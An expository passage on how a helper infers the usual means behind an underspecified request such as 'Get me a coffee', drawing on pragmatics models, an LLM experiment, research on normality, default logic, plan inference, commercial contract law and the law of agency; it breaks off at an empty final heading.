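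Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2016), in *Pragmatic reasoning through semantic inference*, prove that more rounds of reasoning don't help a listener interpret two wordings differently if both fit exactly the same meanings. The literal listener treats the two wordings alike, so the speaker's probabilities for them differ only by a factor that depends on their costs. Because this factor is the same for every meaning, it cancels out when the next listener compares the meanings, and the same happens in every later round. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disputes how far the result reaches. In *Pragmatic non-equivalence despite semantic equivalence*, he presents a model of the same family that gives "pockets" and "a pocket" different readings even though he takes them to be equivalent in meaning. He argues that the proof depends on assumptions about what such a model must look like.

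In an earlier experiment that Bergen and colleagues describe, participants played a communication game once, with three signals of different cost and three meanings of different probability. The signals had no assigned meanings. Participants matched the more expensive signals with the less likely meanings, which the basic model can't do. The result suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on anything specific to English verbs.

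Game theory alone doesn't predict this success either. Suppose there are two signals, and everyone uses the short one for the common meaning and the long one for the rare meaning. No one would gain by changing their own behaviour alone. But the same is true if everyone does the reverse, or uses the short signal for everything and leaves the listener to guess. Some theorists reply that people choose the efficient arrangement because it stands out, but Bergen and colleagues object that this doesn't explain why it stands out. Others show how a population could evolve towards it, but that doesn't explain how two people succeed when they have only one attempt.

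### Two ways to repair the model

Bergen and colleagues' own repair is *lexical uncertainty*. The basic model assumes that everyone knows exactly which meanings each wording fits. In the repaired version, speaker and listener assign probabilities to several possible dictionaries, some of which give a wording a narrower meaning than the ordinary dictionary does.

Suppose that in one dictionary the short request fits any means while the long one fits only unusual means. If a speaker wants something unusual, a literal listener has only a 20% chance of guessing right from the short request but is certain to guess right from the long one. That improvement is worth the extra effort, and with the numbers above the speaker uses the long request 86% of the time. Now suppose instead that the long request fits only the usual means. A speaker who wants the usual means gains much less from the long request,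 because the short one already gives the listener an 80% chance of guessing right. The speaker therefore uses the long request only 9% of the time. A listener who doesn't know which dictionary applies averages over them, and so associates the long request slightly more with the unusual means.

The next table shows the calculation for the coffee request. Each wording may fit the usual means, unusual ones, or both, which gives nine dictionaries. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the two in which one of the means has no wording and treats the other seven as equally likely.

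| Round of reasoning | Probability of the usual means after the short request | After the long request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.99 | Less than 0.01 |

The difference between the wordings starts small but grows quickly, because each round multiplies the difference in log odds (the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against) by α, which is 3 here. In the basic model the difference starts at zero, so multiplying it has no effect. If α were 1, the first round would give 0.81 and 0.79, and later rounds would never widen the gap. The repair therefore correctly makes the long wording count against the usual means, but how strongly depends on how carefully the parties choose their words and how many rounds they reason through, neither of which a helper can easily measure.

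The second repair changes what speaker and listener are trying to do. In *Regularized Conventions*, Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023) give each party a score. The speaker earns a point when the listener guesses the meaning and loses points for the effort the wording takes, while the listener earns a point for guessing correctly. Both also lose more points the further they stray from the ordinary use of the words. An algorithm then searches for a pair of strategies that does well on this combined score.

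This breaks the tie because the scores are averages over many occasions. If the usual means comes up 80% of the time and the rare one 20%, a speaker who uses the long wording for the usual means has to say it four times as often as one who uses it for the rare means. The penalty for departing from ordinary use isn't weighted by frequency. The speaker therefore has more reason to shorten the common request, and the listener learns to read the two wordings differently. Jacob and colleagues report that the method pairs the short wording with the frequent meaning and the long one with the rare meaning, without any extra assumption about dictionaries.

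Evidence from people so far only weakly indicates which repair is better. Participants in four reference games rated how likely each interpretation was. Jacob and colleagues' predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.960, compared with 0.951 for the Rational Speech Act model. The advantage is small, and the games tested which object a speaker was referring to, not how a long wording differs from a short one.

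### A test with a language model

Both repairs need somebody to list the possible wordings and meanings in advance. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, had a language model supply them instead. They wrote 15 short stories, each with a plain sentence, a roundabout sentence, and two paraphrases, one of a typical event and one of an atypical event. A related item contrasts making an audience laugh on purpose, for instance by telling a joke, with making them laugh by mistake. After reading "Alex caused the audience to laugh", a reader should choose the second meaning.

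Their procedure doesn't use the probability calculations above. It follows an older idea, that a simpler way of describing the typical event blocks the longer sentence from describing it:

1. For each of the two events, the language model proposes three sentences that a speaker would naturally use to describe it.
2. It judges whether any of these is simpler than the sentence in the story. If so, the procedure blocks that event as an interpretation.
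3. It judges which event is more likely in the story, without considering the sentence.
4. The procedure picks the most likely event that remains.

In Horn's example, "She stopped the machine" describes the normal event more simply than "She got the machine to stop", so the longer sentence can't mean the normal event and the reader takes it to mean an unusual one.

Tsvilodub and colleagues compared this with directly asking the same language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which paraphrase was closer to the intended meaning. Over the stories, they ran the full procedure four times and the direct question ten times. For the direct question, they tried the two paraphrases in both orders and averaged the results.

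| | Typical event chosen after the plain sentence | Atypical event chosen after the roundabout sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct question | Almost always | Almost never |
| Step-by-step procedure | About 80% | About 80% |

Asked directly, the language model almost always chose the typical event and ignored the wording. The basic Rational Speech Act model makes the same mistake when the usual means is likely enough. The step-by-step procedure responded to the wording but misread about one plain sentence in five. If 95% of the requests a helper heard were plain and each method kept these rates, asking directly would give the right answer about 95% of the time and the procedure about 80%. The procedure is worth using only where roundabout requests are common or where misreading one does a lot of harm.

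The results also provide little evidence about people, since Tsvilodub and colleagues scored the answers in this study against the predictions of linguistic theory rather than human readings. The judgement of which sentence is simpler was sensitive to how they phrased the instructions, which they had adjusted during development. Human raters found the proposed sentences as natural as hand-written ones that suited the same event, so the weakness seems to be in comparing sentences rather than proposing them. GPT-3.5-turbo was also several generations old by 2026, and a newer model might not need the extra steps.

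### What counts as usual

All of these accounts assume that there is a usual way and that both parties know it. The 0.8 in the coffee example appears to be how often people use the machine. But suppose most people in the office take milk from whichever carton is open, even if it has a colleague's name on it. Taking a colleague's milk would then be the most frequent way of making a white coffee, but a requester wouldn't think of it as the normal way and might be annoyed to learn that the helper had done it.

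Experiments in *Normality* (Bear and Knobe, 2017) suggest that people's idea of what is normal combines what happens most with what they think ought to happen. In the first of four studies, 92 people answered questions about 20 quantities, such as hours of television watched in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal amount, and a third gave the normal amount. The table shows the mean answers for five of the quantities.

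| | Average | Ideal | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34.81 | 67.67 | 51.97 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Minutes a doctor is late for an appointment | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |

The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities, compared with about seven expected by chance. The wait for a doctor is one of the exceptions. People would like doctors to be punctual but still regard an 18-minute wait as normal. Across all 20 quantities, the average had about twice as much influence on the answers as the ideal (regression coefficients of 0.70 and 0.33).

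The word "normal" might have an approving tone, so Bear and Knobe also used measures that avoid it. They asked 101 people whether given amounts were large or small, and worked out the point at which an amount began to count as large. This point depended almost entirely on the average, with a coefficient of 0.97, compared with 0.04 for the ideal. Their third study, which was closer to the question of stereotypes, had 542 participants rate descriptions of things such as grandmothers, salads and cars. Some rated how average each one was, some how ideal, and others how good an example of its category. The average and the ideal had more even influence here, with coefficients of 0.52 and 0.39. A sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories was rated a better example of a grandmother than one who bakes but is sometimes grumpy, although people rated the second as more average.

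The fourth study tested cause and effect. Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", and showed 302 people pictures of 100 of them for a second each, with a grade from A to F for how well each one worked. They varied the average length and the length that earned an A. Participants then adjusted a picture to show either a normal stagnar or an average one. Answers from those asked for a normal one shifted towards both the average length and the best length. The best length had no such effect on those asked for an average one, so the first group hadn't just misremembered what they saw. The average and best lengths together explained only about 15% of the variation in answers, so individual judgements of what is normal remained hard to predict.

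Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, generalises from such research that people making sense of everyday life tend to rely on a value-laden notion of the normal rather than a statistical average. If so, a helper who goes by how often people do something will sometimes get the default reading wrong. Such a helper would include other people's milk among the usual ingredients, and would treat leaving the machine dirty as part of the usual method if most people leave it dirty. However, none of the four studies involved requests, and the size of the effect varied considerably between measures. The studies support checking whether people also approve of a frequent means, but they don't provide a formula for combining frequency and approval.

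Values may also affect which means people think of. The psychologists Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman reported in 2017 that people were more likely to call immoral actions impossible when they had to answer quickly than when they had time to reflect. On reflection, anyone would agree that a helper can pick up a colleague's cup. But if people's first sense of what is possible leaves such actions out, the requester may never have considered the cup, and so had no reason to exclude it. That would explain why requesters seldom state constraints that seem obvious afterwards. A helper who searches for anything that would work, as a planning program does, doesn't leave out immoral actions from the start.

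### Whether hearers have defaults at all

Some philosophers and linguists doubt that general principles explain any of this. The philosopher Wayne Davis argues that they *overgenerate*, meaning that the same reasoning would support conclusions that hearers never draw. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own, while "He entered a house" suggests that the house wasn't his. Horn explains the first by the rule to say no more than you must, and the second by the rule to say as much as you can. But the rules don't specify which applies to which sentence, and swapping them would give the wrong reading of both. Davis also points out that long wordings often have no special effect. "Adult female horse" is longer than "mare" but doesn't suggest an unusual mare.

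One reply is to rank the principles, as Levinson does. Davis objects that Levinson's ranking does not easily explain why the broken finger should be the man's own, while the opposite ranking, which the linguist Yan Huang prefers, does not easily explain why the house should be someone else's. Adding probabilities solves only part of the problem. People rarely break anyone else's finger, which would explain the first reading, but they enter their own houses more often than other people's.

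Davis proposes that many implicatures are conventions, common practices that people pick up from earlier speakers and that could have been different. On this view, "Get me a coffee" means coffee from the machine in one office because people there have long used and understood it that way. In another office, the same words could have come to mean coffee from the café. A newcomer would have to learn this from colleagues, because they couldn't work it out from a general principle about short wording.

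His other main objection is that the evidence often leaves the speaker's meaning open. On Grice's account, the hearer *must* attribute a certain belief to the speaker to see the speaker as cooperative, but usually several beliefs would do. Patrick Rysiew later suggested weakening "must" to "is likely to", but Davis had already pointed out that a speaker can mean something even when the evidence doesn't make it more likely than the alternatives. That may be true of what speakers mean, but it is less damaging to advice about how to interpret them. A helper has to act on the evidence available, and the most likely reading is reasonable to act on even though it will sometimes be wrong.

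A related problem is that one expression can have several usual readings. Kasmirli discusses an example from the linguist Anne Bezuidenhout, "Professor White's book is on the table". In a bookshop, this probably means the book the professor wrote. Among librarians handling requests, it probably means the one the professor asked for. Bezuidenhout argues that this leaves Levinson with three options, none of them good. If hearers call up every stereotype each time, the principle saves them no effort. If they call up a different one in each context, the reading isn't a default. If they always call up the same one, they will often have to correct it.

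Kasmirli's suggested solution is a weaker principle, under which hearers look for *a* stereotypical reading of plain wording and use the context to find out which. This suits requests well. "Get me a coffee" means using the machine in an office, asking the waiter in a restaurant, and buying a packet of ground coffee if the helper is going to the supermarket. Each domain can have its own default, even though no default holds everywhere.

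She also questions whether the I-principle adds anything. People use plain wording unless they have a reason not to, so a principle that hearers should interpret it in the normal way doesn't change what they do. The M-principle does, but hearers still have to work out the standard reading before they can look for a different one. A helper must therefore know the usual means even to understand a request for an unusual one.

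The most developed alternative is *relevance theory*, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson introduced in the 1980s. They hold that hearers have no need for stored default readings, because they can infer the meaning afresh from whatever the context brings to mind. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, describe the process:

1. Take the interpretation that comes to mind most easily, together with the assumptions that support it.
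2. Check whether it gives the hearer enough of what they expected to get from the utterance, given the effort involved.
3. If it does, accept it as what the speaker meant.
4. If not, try the next most accessible interpretation, and give up if the search becomes too much work.

In their example, Peter offers Mary coffee and she says that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. Cola and tea are energising drinks too, but Peter thinks of coffee first because he has just mentioned it. That is enough for him to understand that she has declined, so he can stop interpreting her answer.

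In the office, this process usually leads the helper to the coffee machine, as Levinson's does, because the usual way tends to come to mind first. The accounts differ when the context favours something else. Suppose a colleague has just praised the new café across the street, and the requester says, "Get me a coffee." According to relevance theorists, the helper may think of the café straight away and never consider the machine. On Levinson's account, the helper would first take the request to mean the machine and then drop that reading.

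Critics, including Levinson, have objected to relevance theory on much the same grounds as Davis objected to Grice. Nobody has found a way to measure the benefit of an interpretation or the effort it takes, so it is easy to claim afterwards that the correct reading offered the best balance of the two. Unger and Buschmeier respond by building a probabilistic model of interpretation in a logic programming language, which at least requires them to state what the hearer knows and how accessible each assumption is.

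Response times offer a more direct test. Levinson predicts that people who hear "some" automatically take it to mean "some but not all", and need extra time to get back to the literal meaning, "some and possibly all". Relevance theorists predict the opposite order. Lewis Bott and Ira Noveck tested this in French with sentences such as "Some giraffes have long necks", which is true if "some" allows "all" and false if it doesn't. After reviewing this and other experiments, Kasmirli concludes that implicature depends more on context than Levinson allows. But the experiments she reviews mostly test "some" and similar words, which form a short, fixed scale with "all". The usual ways of getting coffee or stopping a car depend on knowledge of the world, and people might store them differently.

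A helper can use the default reading without settling how human hearers arrive at theirs, but that dispute does affect how much to rely on a stored answer. Someone who has worked in the office for years can go to the coffee machine by habit, provided they notice when a colleague has just been praising the café. A new employee has no habit yet, so they have to infer the usual way from the machine in the corner and the cups on people's desks.

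## Writing usual ways as rules and ranking them when they conflict

A colleague could help the new employee by writing down the office's habits. "A coffee means one from the machine" would be a sensible first entry, but it fails when the machine is out of order, and nobody could list every exception in advance. The new employee needs a rule to follow unless there is a reason not to. Logicians have worked out how to write such rules and what happens when two of them conflict. Courts face a similar problem when an agreement leaves something unsaid and they must decide which habits fill the gap.

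### The form of a default

The computer scientist Raymond Reiter, in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), treated conclusions drawn by default as beliefs that later observations may overturn. His system keeps two kinds of information apart. Hard facts are ordinary statements of logic. Defaults are rules of inference that fill some of the gaps the facts leave. Each default has three parts:

- The *prerequisite* is what the reasoner must already believe.
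- The *justification* is what must be consistent with everything the reasoner believes.
- The *conclusion* is what the reasoner may then believe as well.

In the order prerequisite : justification / conclusion, the coffee rule is:

*coffee requested : use the machine / use the machine*

If somebody has asked for a coffee, and using the machine is consistent with everything else the helper believes, the helper may conclude that it should use the machine. This requires only that the helper has no information that rules the machine out. The helper doesn't have to establish that the machine has beans, water and power.

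Now suppose the helper learns from a note on the machine that it is broken, and already knows that nobody can use a broken machine. Using the machine is no longer consistent with the facts, so the default doesn't apply and the helper drops the conclusion without deleting any earlier fact or changing the rule. Logicians call a system *non-monotonic* when new information can remove a conclusion. The helper would need another rule to conclude that it should go to the café.

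Another way to handle the exception is to write it into the justification:

*coffee requested : use the machine, and the machine is not broken / use the machine*

This has the same form as a common notation in logic programming. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021), which describes a program that learns such rules from examples, states that something flies if it is a bird and is not abnormal, and lists being a penguin as a way of being abnormal. "Not" here means that the program has failed to show the thing is abnormal. New exceptions can be added to the list without changing the main rule.

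The coffee rule's conclusion is about what to do. For a rule about what the requester has in mind, the exception would instead be that the requester knows the machine is broken, because a requester who hasn't heard about the fault still means the machine.

Defaults also don't suit every statement containing the word "most". In *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, Reiter and Criscuolo (1980) contrast "Most birds fly" with "Most voters prefer Carter". People who learn that Polly is a bird assume that she flies, but they don't assume that Maureen prefers Carter just because she is a voter, even if a majority of voters do. Their test is to replace "most" with "typically", which sounds right for the birds and wrong for the voters. A count of how often colleagues use the machine therefore doesn't by itself justify a default, which fits the earlier evidence about what people regard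 as normal.

### Two rules and two answers

Suppose the office has a second habit:

*coffee requested and guests present : go to the café / go to the café*

A requester with guests in the room asks for a coffee, and the helper will get it from only one place. The prerequisites of both the machine rule and the café rule hold. If the helper applies the machine rule first, going to the café becomes inconsistent with what it believes, which blocks the café rule. Applying the café rule first blocks the machine rule in the same way. The helper can therefore arrive at either of two sets of beliefs, each reasonable on its own but incompatible with the other.

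Reiter calls such a set an *extension*. The test for one starts with the hard facts and adds whatever follows from them by logic or by an applicable default, checking each default's justification against the proposed set. The proposed set is an extension if the result matches it exactly. "Coffee requested, guests present, use the machine" passes, and so does the same set with the café in place of the machine. "Coffee requested, guests present", with no means included, fails because it blocks neither rule.

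An extension is a set of beliefs that one may acceptably hold, and when there are several, the logic gives no reason to prefer one. A bold reasoner picks one and acts on it, while a cautious reasoner believes only what all the extensions share. In the example, both extensions include "machine or café" and neither includes the colleague's cup, so the cautious helper has narrowed the options but doesn't know whether to go to the machine or the café.

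### Letting the more specific rule win

Most people would say that the helper should go to the café. The café rule applies only to requests made with guests present, so it is narrower than the general habit, and whoever made it presumably knew about that habit and wanted something different for guests. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, builds this preference into the idea of a default, which is general knowledge to use when no more specific knowledge applies. For example, if the rules are that birds fly and emus don't, we should expect an emu not to fly.

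In Reiter's original logic, somebody has to write the preference in. Reiter and Criscuolo do it by adding the special case to the justification of the general rule:

*coffee requested : use the machine, and no guests are present / use the machine*

When the helper knows that guests are present, the machine rule is blocked and only the café remains. The rule still applies when the helper has no information about guests.

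Reiter had earlier claimed that all naturally occurring defaults are *normal*, meaning that their justification and conclusion are the same, as in the first coffee rule. He and Criscuolo withdrew the claim after looking at how defaults interact. The table lists some of their examples.

| Rules | Case | What one should conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Quebecois are Canadians. Canadians are typically native English speakers, but Quebecois typically are not. | A Quebecois | Not a native English speaker |
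| High school dropouts are typically adults. Adults are typically employed. | A high school dropout | Nothing about employment |
| Republicans are typically not pacifists. Quakers typically are. | A Quaker who is a Republican | Nothing about pacifism |
| Full-time students are typically not employed. Adults typically are. | An adult full-time student | Not employed |

In the first case, the more specific rule wins, because everyone from Quebec is Canadian. In the second, nothing contradicts the conclusion that a dropout has a job, but the conclusion is still unwarranted, because what is typical of adults may not be typical of those who left school early. Chaining rules about office habits can fail in the same way. Requests from the night shift may typically be for coffee, and requests for coffee may typically mean coffee from the machine, but the night shift brings its own flask because the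 machine room is locked.

Specificity can't rank the two rules in the Quaker case, because neither group falls entirely within the other. Reiter and Criscuolo add an exception to each rule, so that no conclusion follows about someone who is both a Quaker and a Republican. An office would have the same problem if it had one rule to use the café for guests and another to use the machine for anyone in a hurry. When a requester with guests is in a hurry, the helper can't work out where to go from the rules as written.

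The last row is harder. Neither being a full-time student nor being an adult logically implies the other, yet the rule about students should still take priority. People see this immediately because they know why students tend not to have jobs. A program that compares only the logical scope of the two conditions would treat this case like the Quaker one. One could add a rule that full-time students are typically adults and use it to compare the conditions, but somebody has to notice that the rule is needed.

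A set of normal defaults always has at least one extension, and adding another normal default may enlarge an existing extension but never destroys it. The repairs remove both guarantees by putting exceptions in the rules' justifications. Suppose an office has three helpers and three rules: Ann goes unless Ben is going, Ben goes unless Cat is going, and Cat goes unless Ann is going. If only Ann goes, Ben should go too, because Cat is staying, but then Ann shouldn't go. Every other combination fails in a similar way, so these rules have no extension, though each looked harmless when written. Reiter and Criscuolo conclude that whoever maintains a set of defaults has to check how the rules interact, which is a different job from checking that the facts are consistent.

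Specificity measures how narrow a rule's conditions are, and a narrow rule may be unimportant. "No drinks in the server room" is broad. "When the night engineer asks for a coffee, take it to wherever she is working" is narrower, at least about who is asking and what for, but a helper who put it first would take coffee into the server room whenever she was working there. A designer can instead give each rule a numerical priority. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, discuss an agent who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The rule about the child should take precedence, so the designer can give it a higher number. But they point out that most systems for reasoning about obligations leave the grounds for the number implicit.

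Their remedy is to add rules that run from purposes to actions, such as "in order to save a life, help the child" and "in order not to break promises, meet the friend", so that the agent can compare the purposes. The same method would explain why the café comes first when guests are present, if the café rule is for hospitality and the machine rule is for saving a few minutes and euros. It also handles the guests who are in a hurry, provided the helper can judge whether hospitality or speed matters more that afternoon.

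Pandžić and colleagues also use an example from Thomason to show how defaults about wishes can go wrong. Someone wants decaf, and can have it only if the café has some. A reasoner who treats both statements as ordinary defaults concludes that she will have decaf, and then that the café must have some, which is wishful thinking. Similarly, a requester's wish for café coffee is no evidence that the café is open, although her request may show that she thinks it is.

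### Default inferences about a person's plan

In 1990 the computer scientist Sandra Carberry used defaults to work out the plans of people who consult an advice system. A caller who asks how late a supermarket is open probably wants to buy groceries, though some people go there to cash a cheque. Earlier systems could not treat buying groceries as the more likely plan, or revise a mistaken belief about a plan. Carberry wanted a system that would make the obvious guess, postpone doubtful ones, and drop a guess that turned out wrong.

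Her method ranks the possible goals by *plausibility*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the evidence fails to count against a goal. The scores need not add up to 1, since the same evidence can leave several goals fully plausible. In her examples, the system infers a goal by default if two conditions hold:

1. The goal's plausibility is above 0.9.
2. No other goal comes within 0.7 of it.

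She would set these thresholds by how much is at stake, so a medical system would have different ones from a travel system.

Carberry's examples come from advising students. Sue, who seems to want an undergraduate degree, asks about a course in probability theory. The system gives a mathematics major a plausibility of 1.00 and a computer science major 0.15, so it infers mathematics. For the degree that the major belongs to, it gives a Bachelor of Arts 1.00 and a Bachelor of Science 0.85. This gap is too small for the system to choose between them, so it records only that the major is part of some degree.

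Another student, Al, asks about two courses. The first, in electrical engineering, suggests a major in either electrical engineering or computer science. The second, in computer science, suggests either computer science or mathematics. The two courses together justify computer science as the default, though neither does alone, because it is the only major that fits both. The combined calculation gives it 0.99, against about 0.06 for each of the others. The system then infers from the major that Al wants a Bachelor of Science, with a plausibility of 1.00 against 0.26 for a Bachelor of Arts.

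Then the system learns that Al is not pursuing a Bachelor of Science. He might say so, or he might ask about a language requirement that both parties know applies only to the other degree. The system withdraws the Bachelor of Science and has to decide whether to keep the belief that led to it. Carberry's rule for two linked defaults, where nothing else has confirmed either, is as follows:

1. Look at the alternatives to the withdrawn conclusion. If at least one was reasonably plausible, keep the earlier belief and recalculate the scores without the withdrawn option.
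2. If none was, withdraw the earlier belief too.

Here a Bachelor of Arts was a real possibility, so the system still believes that Al is majoring in computer science. With the Bachelor of Science ruled out, the Bachelor of Arts rises to 1.00. The only other entry, for any goal not on the list, is at 0.04, so the system adopts the Bachelor of Arts by default.

The same procedure applies in the office. Suppose a helper believes that the requested drinks are for guests and infers that the requester wants café coffee. The requester then says, "Not from the café." If someone in the office might conceivably serve guests machine coffee, the helper should keep believing that the drinks are for guests and use the machine. If nobody there would ever do so, the helper should also doubt that the drinks are for guests.

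Carberry warns against inferring a goal from an action just because people with that goal typically take that action. People who register for the Selective Service, the US military draft register, typically go to the post office to do it. If the system already believes that somebody wants to register, a trip to the post office supports that belief. But someone seen going to the post office is probably not going there to register, so the trip alone doesn't justify the inference. A helper can make the same mistake by reasoning that because guests typically get café coffee, a request for café coffee must be for guests.

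In this approach, the system treats an inferred goal as established once it passes the thresholds, and bases later inferences on it. Carberry cites psychological work suggesting that people also reason this way, and argues that a system should prefer decisions it can explain over the most probable model of the user. But errors add up, so if each of three successive guesses were right nine times in ten, all three would be right only about 73% of the time. Her revision rules limit the damage only if the user happens to mention something that exposes the error. She supplied the scores for the examples herself and gave no results from real users, so the work shows how such a system would behave but not how often it would be right.

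### From an order to a want and an intention

Carberry's system needs separate scores for each domain. The philosopher Nicholas Asher and the linguist Alex Lascarides looked for general rules that connect what people want, believe and intend. Their *Intentions and Information in Discourse* uses the symbol > for "if … then normally …". Such a rule applies when its condition holds and nothing blocks it. If two rules conflict and one's condition logically implies the other's, the more specific rule wins. They call this the Penguin Principle, because the rule that penguins normally don't fly overrides the rule that birds normally do.

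Their main rule about action is a defeasible version of the practical syllogism, the inference from an end to a means. Person A normally intends ψ if:

- A wants φ and believes that φ is not yet true; and
- A believes that adding ψ to what she already knows would, by default, eventually make φ true, and that φ would not follow without ψ.

The last clause keeps the rule from producing pointless intentions. If the requester believes a colleague is already bringing her a coffee, the rule gives no reason to think she intends the helper to fetch one.

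Asher and Lascarides also use the rule in reverse. If A wants φ, believes it isn't true yet, and intends ψ, then A normally believes that ψ will lead to φ. They apply this to two sentences: "George Bush supports big business. He's sure to veto House Bill 1711." A listener who knows that the speaker wants to convince him that Bush will veto the bill can infer that the speaker thinks the first sentence supports this. The listener concludes that the bill must be bad for big business, although he knew nothing about it before.

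That paper deals with statements. To start from an order, the helper needs a further default, that people who order something normally want it. The chain for "Go to the café and get me a coffee" would then run:

1. The requester normally wants what she has ordered, so she wants a coffee.
2. She has also made clear that she intends the helper to go to the café.
3. By the reversed rule, she normally believes that going to the café will get her one.
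4. So she normally believes that the café is open.

Any of these steps can fail. An actor rehearsing a scene may say the same words without wanting anything. A helper who knows the café has closed can keep the first three conclusions and treat the fourth as the requester's mistake, much as Pollack's answerer does with a plan that won't work.

For the bare request "Get me a coffee", the forward rule gives too many answers. The requester believes that the machine would produce a coffee, that the café would, and, if she thought about it, that the colleague's cup would, so the rule alone implies that she intends all three. Asher and Lascarides acknowledge the corresponding problem for the reversed rule, which usually allows several inferences, and mention that other researchers handle it with a system of weights. The usual way of getting coffee has to be added as a separate default.

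Ten years later, in *Imperatives in Dialogue* (Lascarides and Asher, 2004), they turned to orders and argued that the surrounding conversation affects both which action an imperative describes and whether the speaker is commanding it. For example, "Put a cup under the spout and press the green button" is an answer if somebody has asked how the coffee machine works, but an order if a manager says it while pointing at an empty cup. They explain such effects by relations between utterances, such as one action following another, one utterance giving more detail about an earlier one, or a speaker correcting what came before. They consider this better than inferring the speaker's plan separately. In "Go to the café. Get me a coffee", the second sentence doesn't mention a place, but if it describes the next event in a sequence, the coffee comes from the café.

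*Command Dialogues*, by Atkinson, Girle and colleagues, expresses the exceptions as questions. It treats a command as a presumptive argument that a particular agent should carry out an action, with a set of critical questions whose answers can defeat the presumption. This suits a helper who is talking to the requester, because the helper can ask her directly, for example, "Is the action possible?", whereas an exception within a justification has no effect until the helper happens to learn that it holds.

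### How contract law ranks unstated terms

Judges often have to decide what two businesses agreed to when their contract doesn't cover the point in dispute. The parties may have habits that differ from those of their trade. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial transactions that every US state has adopted at least in part, ranks these habits. The coffee examples below are only analogies.

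| Rank | Source | What it consists of | Coffee example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Express terms | What the parties said or wrote | "From the café, please" |
| 2 | Course of performance | How a party has repeatedly performed this same agreement, with the other party knowing and not objecting | Under a standing request for a morning coffee, the helper has used the machine all week and the requester has drunk it |
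| 3 | Course of dealing | Conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that gives them a common understanding | On previous projects, this requester had the helper go to the café |
| 4 | Usage of trade | A regular practice in a place, vocation or trade | People in this office use the machine |

A court first looks for a reasonable reading that is consistent with the words, the parties' conduct and the trade's habits. It follows the higher-ranked source over the lower one only if it can't find such a reading.

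The order ranks evidence by where it comes from rather than by how narrow a rule's conditions are, although it resembles a ranking by specificity. What the parties said about this deal comes first, then what they did under it, then what they did before it, and finally what other people do. A detailed trade custom about one kind of delivery therefore ranks below a broad habit of the two parties. Similarly, the helper should give more weight to what a requester has accepted before than to what the rest of the office does, however precise the office habit is.

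A practice qualifies as a usage of trade if people in a place or line of business observe it so regularly that others can justifiably expect it to be observed in the transaction at hand. It doesn't have to be ancient or universal. The official commentary accepts a practice that the great majority of decent dealers follow, even if a few who cut corners do not, so whether a practice qualifies depends partly on approval as well as frequency. The party who relies on a usage has to prove that it exists and how far it extends. It can bind a party who works in the trade or who knows or should know of the practice. A visitor from another company who asks for a coffee in the corridor may therefore not be bound by the office's habit of using the machine.

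In *Nanakuli Paving & Rock Co. v. Shell Oil Co.*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1981, a trade usage changed the effect of a written price. Nanakuli, a paving contractor in Hawaii, bought its asphalt from Shell under a long-term contract that set the price as Shell's posted price at delivery. In January 1974 Shell raised that price from $44 to $76 a ton, after Nanakuli had already committed to paving jobs at prices based on the old figure. Nanakuli argued that suppliers to the local paving trade customarily gave "price protection", charging the old price for work a contractor had already taken on.

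A jury agreed with Nanakuli, the trial judge overturned the verdict, and the appeals court restored it. Shell had objected that the evidence of the custom came mostly from companies selling other paving materials, such as crushed rock. The appeals court held that the jury could treat the whole paving trade as the relevant one, since Shell dealt with it closely enough to be expected to know its customs. Shell had also protected Nanakuli from the only two earlier price increases under the contract, which was evidence of a course of performance.

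The express term was the difficult part because it outranks both. The court reasoned that price protection limited the posted price without cancelling it, because Nanakuli would still pay that price on everything except work it had committed to before an increase. The jury could therefore read the custom and the contract as consistent, and the court did not have to use the ranking to decide the matter. A critic could reply that Shell's contract named the price at delivery, and that almost any custom can be described as a limited exception, so this reasoning gives express terms less authority than the statute does.

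The coffee version is less contentious. "Get me a coffee from the machine" seems to name one machine. But if everyone in the office uses the one upstairs when the nearer one is broken, the helper can follow that custom and still do what the requester said. Going to the café would contradict her words, and a habit of going there wouldn't justify it.

### What an agent may do without being told

The law of agency is closer to a helper's position than contract law is, because it concerns someone who acts on another person's behalf. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published by the American Law Institute in 2006, summarises the US rules. Under section 2.02, an agent has authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. Lawyers call the unstated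 part *implied authority*. For example, someone employed to run a shop can normally order stock without a separate instruction for each delivery.

Whether the agent's understanding is reasonable depends on two tests, in this order:

1. If the agent knows what the principal meant, that meaning governs.
2. Otherwise, the agent should read the instruction as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context, what the agent has notice of, and the duty of loyalty to the principal.

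Under the first test, what the helper knows about the requester overrides custom. If the requester always says "a coffee" when she wants tea, and the helper knows it, the helper should bring tea. The second test allows for honest mistakes, so an act can be authorised even if it isn't the means the requester intended. If a helper uses the machine because everyone does, but the requester was silently hoping for the café, the helper has still acted with authority, and the requester may be disappointed without having grounds for complaint.

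The section's test is what the agent reasonably understands when deciding how to act. A helper who set off for the machine and then sees guests arrive has to reconsider, just as Reiter's reasoner withdraws a conclusion when a new fact arrives. The objective also doesn't authorise every means of achieving it. According to the commentary, serious consequences for the principal, such as legal liability, can cast doubt on whether she authorised an act, even if her instructions left the agent some discretion. Taking a colleague's drink is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit, but a reasonable person wouldn't read permission to do so into a request for coffee.

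### Defaults that make people speak up

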